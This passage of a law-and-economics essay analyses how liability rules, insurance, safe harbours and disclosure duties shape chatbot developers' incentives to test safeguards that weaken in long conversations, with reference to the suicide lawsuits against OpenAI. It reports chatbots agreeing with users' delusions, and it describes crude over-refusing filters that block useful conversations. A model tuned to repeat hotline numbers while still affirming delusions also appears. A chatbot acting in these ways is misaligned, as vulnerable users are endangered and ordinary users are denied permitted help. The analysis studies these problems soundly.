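A court can remove the advantage of not knowing by holding the developer to what a careful company would have learned. In the example, a careful developer would run the $2 million test because it reduces expected losses by $10 million. Half the time, the test replaces $30 million of harm with a $10 million fix. A developer that skipped the test would be negligent and would owe damages if the weakness hurt people, so not testing would again cost it $15 million on average.

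Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Operational Agency* that the law already treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. They add that a company's safety logs and risk assessments can create a duty to act on them. This would help the Raines if OpenAI's systems flagged as many of Adam's messages as the family alleges.

This rule's weakness is that the family has to prove what a careful developer would have tested and that the test would have found the problem. That is hard when a type of failure is new, but it gets easier as researchers and companies publish tests of long conversations, because a developer can less easily claim that nobody knew how to run one.

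### Partial fixes

Suppose the $10 million fix prevents only half of the harm. If the weakness exists, the fix and the remaining harm together cost $25 million, so the average cost with testing and fixing is $14.5 million. Under strict liability the developer would still test, though doing so would save it only $500,000 on average. This is the right outcome because society saves the same amount.

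Under negligence, a developer that tests and installs the fix pays $7 million, and users bear the remaining $7.5 million of expected harm. If the developer skips the test, its expected liability depends on how the court calculates damages. If it owes only for the harm the fix would have prevented, it expects to pay $7.5 million, so it will test. If it owes for all the harm, it expects to pay $15 million and would be willing to spend up to $10 million on a test worth at most $2.5 million to society.

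Negligence can encourage too much testing as well as too little. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Shavell and Louis Kaplow reached a similar conclusion, because a company that learns how to meet the standard of care escapes liability altogether. For long conversations, though, too little testing seems the more likely problem, since OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts.

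### People who never sue and companies that cannot pay

Many injured people never sue. Some families will not know that the person who died had been talking to a chatbot, and others will be unable to prove what caused the death. If the developer ends up paying for only 40% of the harm, not testing costs it $6 million on average, less than the $7 million it would spend on testing and fixing. Testing would save the developer money only if it had to pay for more than about 47% of the harm.

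Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages. If victims recovered for only 40% of the harm, awards two and a half times as large would restore the full $15 million. But California does not allow punitive damages merely because most victims never sue.

A company with few assets has a similar reason not to test. A company worth only $12 million cannot lose more than that, so not testing costs it at most $6 million on average. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). It is less of a concern with OpenAI than with a small startup that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

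One response is to make the AI provider liable instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of one provider and the businesses that use its technology. Making the provider liable directly increases safety spending, but it reduces everyone's profits and so limits what they can spend on safety. In one version of the model, the provider raises its fees to cover the liability, and safety spending does not change.

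Regulation could fill some of the gaps left by liability. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that lawsuits provide too little incentive to reduce risk when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, while regulators often know too little about the risk. Using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, a regulator could require every developer to test long conversations, including developers too small to pay damages, and lawsuits could address dangers the regulator had not foreseen.

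### What insurers might do

Insurance can make skipping tests more attractive. In the partial-fix example, a developer that tests will pay $2 million if there is no weakness and $27 million if there is one. A cautious company might prefer to skip the test and pay an insurer a fixed $15 million, even though testing costs slightly less on average. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this preference can leave companies with too little incentive to learn about their own risks.

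Insurers could strengthen the incentive to test by charging less to developers that test long conversations, or by refusing to cover those that don't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the scope of liability limits how far insurers can act as regulators in this way, and that no-fault liability generally makes them more useful in that role. If developers paid only for known defects, an insurer would have little reason to want more testing.

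Insurers may not want this role. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes such claims has no reason to inspect a developer's tests. However, a developer without cover must pay its own losses, which gives a wealthy company a stronger reason to test.

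### Safe harbours and the choice of test

A safe harbour protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet a set standard. Henderson and colleagues propose one for companies that follow best practices for reducing false statements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

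For safeguards that weaken in long use, the incentive to test and fix depends on what the standard requires. Suppose the developer in the original example can also run single-message tests, which cost $200,000 and find the weakness only one time in ten. If those tests were enough to protect it from liability, it would run them and spend $700,000 on average, including the occasional fix. Users would still face $13.5 million of expected harm.

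Some existing safety standards require testing only up to a set limit. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but no longer. A chatbot standard that required testing only up to 20 turns would miss the longer conversations that matter most in the lawsuits.

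A good standard would therefore cover whole conversations and series of chats, and a developer would lose its protection if it learned of a danger that the required tests miss. Liability outside the safe harbour must also exceed the cost of joining. A developer that owes nothing for unknown defects has no reason to spend $7 million on extra protection.

Federal policy could push states towards narrower standards. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects a specific duty, such as California's requirement for crisis protocols, to survive such a limit more easily than a duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards. Long conversations need the second kind of duty. But a rule about unlawful use would probably matter more in a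 case about a shooting than in one about a user's suicide, which is not a crime.

### Whether liability punishes candour

OpenAI told the public about a weakness, and the families suing it now quote the statement in court. Other developers may conclude that saying nothing is safer.

Suppose a developer has found a weakness that causes $30 million in harm but has not yet fixed it. If it stays quiet, victims will recover for 30% of the harm, and the developer will pay $9 million. If it publishes, more victims will realise what happened and be able to prove it, so the share will rise to 60% and the developer will pay $18 million. It would do better to fix the weakness before publishing, but users need the warning most before the fix. If it stays quiet and its internal tests come out in discovery, however, it may face punitive damages or a state suit for deception.

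Requiring companies to publish test results could lead them to test less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers learn more from each test, but companies run fewer tests because a bad result would reduce their sales. Either disclosure rule can be better for society, and the same is true under negligence.

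Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers get full compensation for any harm and so don't need to know the risk. Assuming full compensation is unrealistic for chatbots, because no payment can compensate someone who has died. A warning might also lead people to use the product more safely, which the main model leaves out.

The best solution is probably to require both testing and disclosure, so that a developer can't avoid disclosing a defect by not testing for it. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies learn, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

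Lawmakers could also stop plaintiffs from using a developer's published safety findings to prove negligence, much as federal courts restrict evidence of later repairs. That would encourage candour but take away some of the families' best evidence. Under a more modest rule, courts would treat prompt publication as a reason against awarding punitive damages but would not change ordinary compensation.

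### Over-refusal

A developer may have to pay if its chatbot's answer hurts someone, but it rarely has to pay if a refusal leaves someone without help. This difference can push developers towards safeguards that are too blunt.

In the original example, suppose the developer could install a crude filter for $1 million. It would prevent all the harm but block so many useful conversations that users would lose $20 million in value. Under strict liability, the filter would be much cheaper for the developer than testing and fixing, but it would cost society $21 million in total, more than leaving the weakness alone.

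Competition limits this problem, because people may leave a chatbot that keeps refusing them. Altman's complaint that ChatGPT's restrictions had made it less enjoyable suggests that OpenAI feels this pressure. But the developer counts only its own lost revenue, which may be much less than the value its users lose, especially if they use a free version.

Henderson and colleagues worry about the same effect in defamation law, where broad liability could produce chatbots that say only nice things about people or refuse to discuss them at all. Negligence and the risk-utility test handle this better than a truly strict rule because the jury can consider how a safeguard would burden ordinary users. Even so, a developer that chose the crude filter would face little risk of lawsuits from the people it turned away.

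### Does product liability make products safer?

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether liability works as well in practice as in these examples. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Companies already have reasons to make those products safe, because dangerous ones lose customers and attract regulators. For every dollar victims receive through the liability system, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

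They also found little evidence that liability had improved safety. For makers of small aircraft, liability and defence costs rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but studies could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. An earlier study of general accident rates found no visible effect either, although it included many accidents unrelated to defective products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies examined the move from negligence to strict liability, so they cannot show what would happen if injured customers had no right to sue. Lawsuits also uncover information that customers and regulators then use. In interviews from the early 1980s, executives at large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though they often found it unclear what the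 law required of them.

Goldberg and Zipursky also object on moral grounds, arguing that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable, whether or not the lawsuit prevents future accidents. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation.

The evidence does not strongly support either side. Goldberg and Zipursky quote a 2009 review by the law professor Mark Geistfeld, who concluded that the link between liability and product risk "is hard to identify empirically". Accident rates depend on many things besides liability, and the studies use rough proxies for the relevant facts.

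Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning makes the case for liability look stronger for chatbots than for aircraft or medicines. In 2010 the part of the Food and Drug Administration that reviews medicines had about 3,000 employees, and no American agency checks chatbots in a comparable way before release. Users also can't easily see that safeguards weaken in long conversations, so they are unlikely to switch to a chatbot that lacks the problem. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops flying stones. If neither buyers nor regulators understand its value, the threat of a lawsuit may persuade manufacturers to add it, though they caution that a court might not understand its value either. They also write that their method applies to services, so the argument would not change if courts classified ChatGPT as a service.

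### Proposals for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities where people must pay for the resulting harm even if they are careful. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects three other writers' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

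The dynamite comparison works better for catastrophes than for chatbot conversations. The law reserves that kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Dynamite also tends to injure strangers, whereas the people hurt in most of the chatbot cases were users. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability to strangers is easier to justify, because strangers cannot punish a company by buying elsewhere.

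Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, favours a product liability framework modelled on the one for medical products, whose makers face both regulation and lawsuits. This would preserve the exchange of information that Goldberg and Zipursky value, because evidence from lawsuits could lead regulators to improve their tests.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability fits an AI system that works as a limited tool, but that courts need to examine the interaction when a person and an AI share control over a longer period. A conversation lasting months seems to be the second kind of case. But if the same model's safeguards weaken for many users, the fault is in the tool, even though it appears only during long interactions.

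Liability can also encourage developers to fix only the visible problems. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the small incidents that serve as warnings of catastrophes without doing much to prevent the catastrophes themselves. Similarly, a chatbot developer could train its model to repeat a hotline number, which looks good in a transcript, while the model continues to agree with a user's delusions.

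### What companies changed after families sued

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia filed her suit, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it already faced a dozen suits in California. These substantial changes resemble some of what the plaintiffs had asked for.

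The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, because the companies were also under pressure from the press and lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law in October. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the Raines sued. It restored the model within days because users complained, which suggests that commercial reasons affected the timing at least as much as legal ones.

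In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that its latest improvements for long conversations built on more than two years of work with mental health and safety experts, so the work would have begun before the Raines' suit. The suit could still have had an effect by giving an existing project more staff or an earlier deadline. The improvements covered the same dangers as the families' suits, and OpenAI said it might later extend the methods to biology and cybersecurity. It may have started with these dangers because they were bringing it to court, or because they were the most likely to kill its users.

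Comparing companies does not settle the question either. Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the San Francisco cases, also reported large improvements in how its models handle suicide and self-harm. Developers might have made these changes without being sued, or the lawsuits against one company might have frightened the others. OpenAI's internal messages about why it chose particular deadlines would be much better evidence, and the families can request them in discovery.
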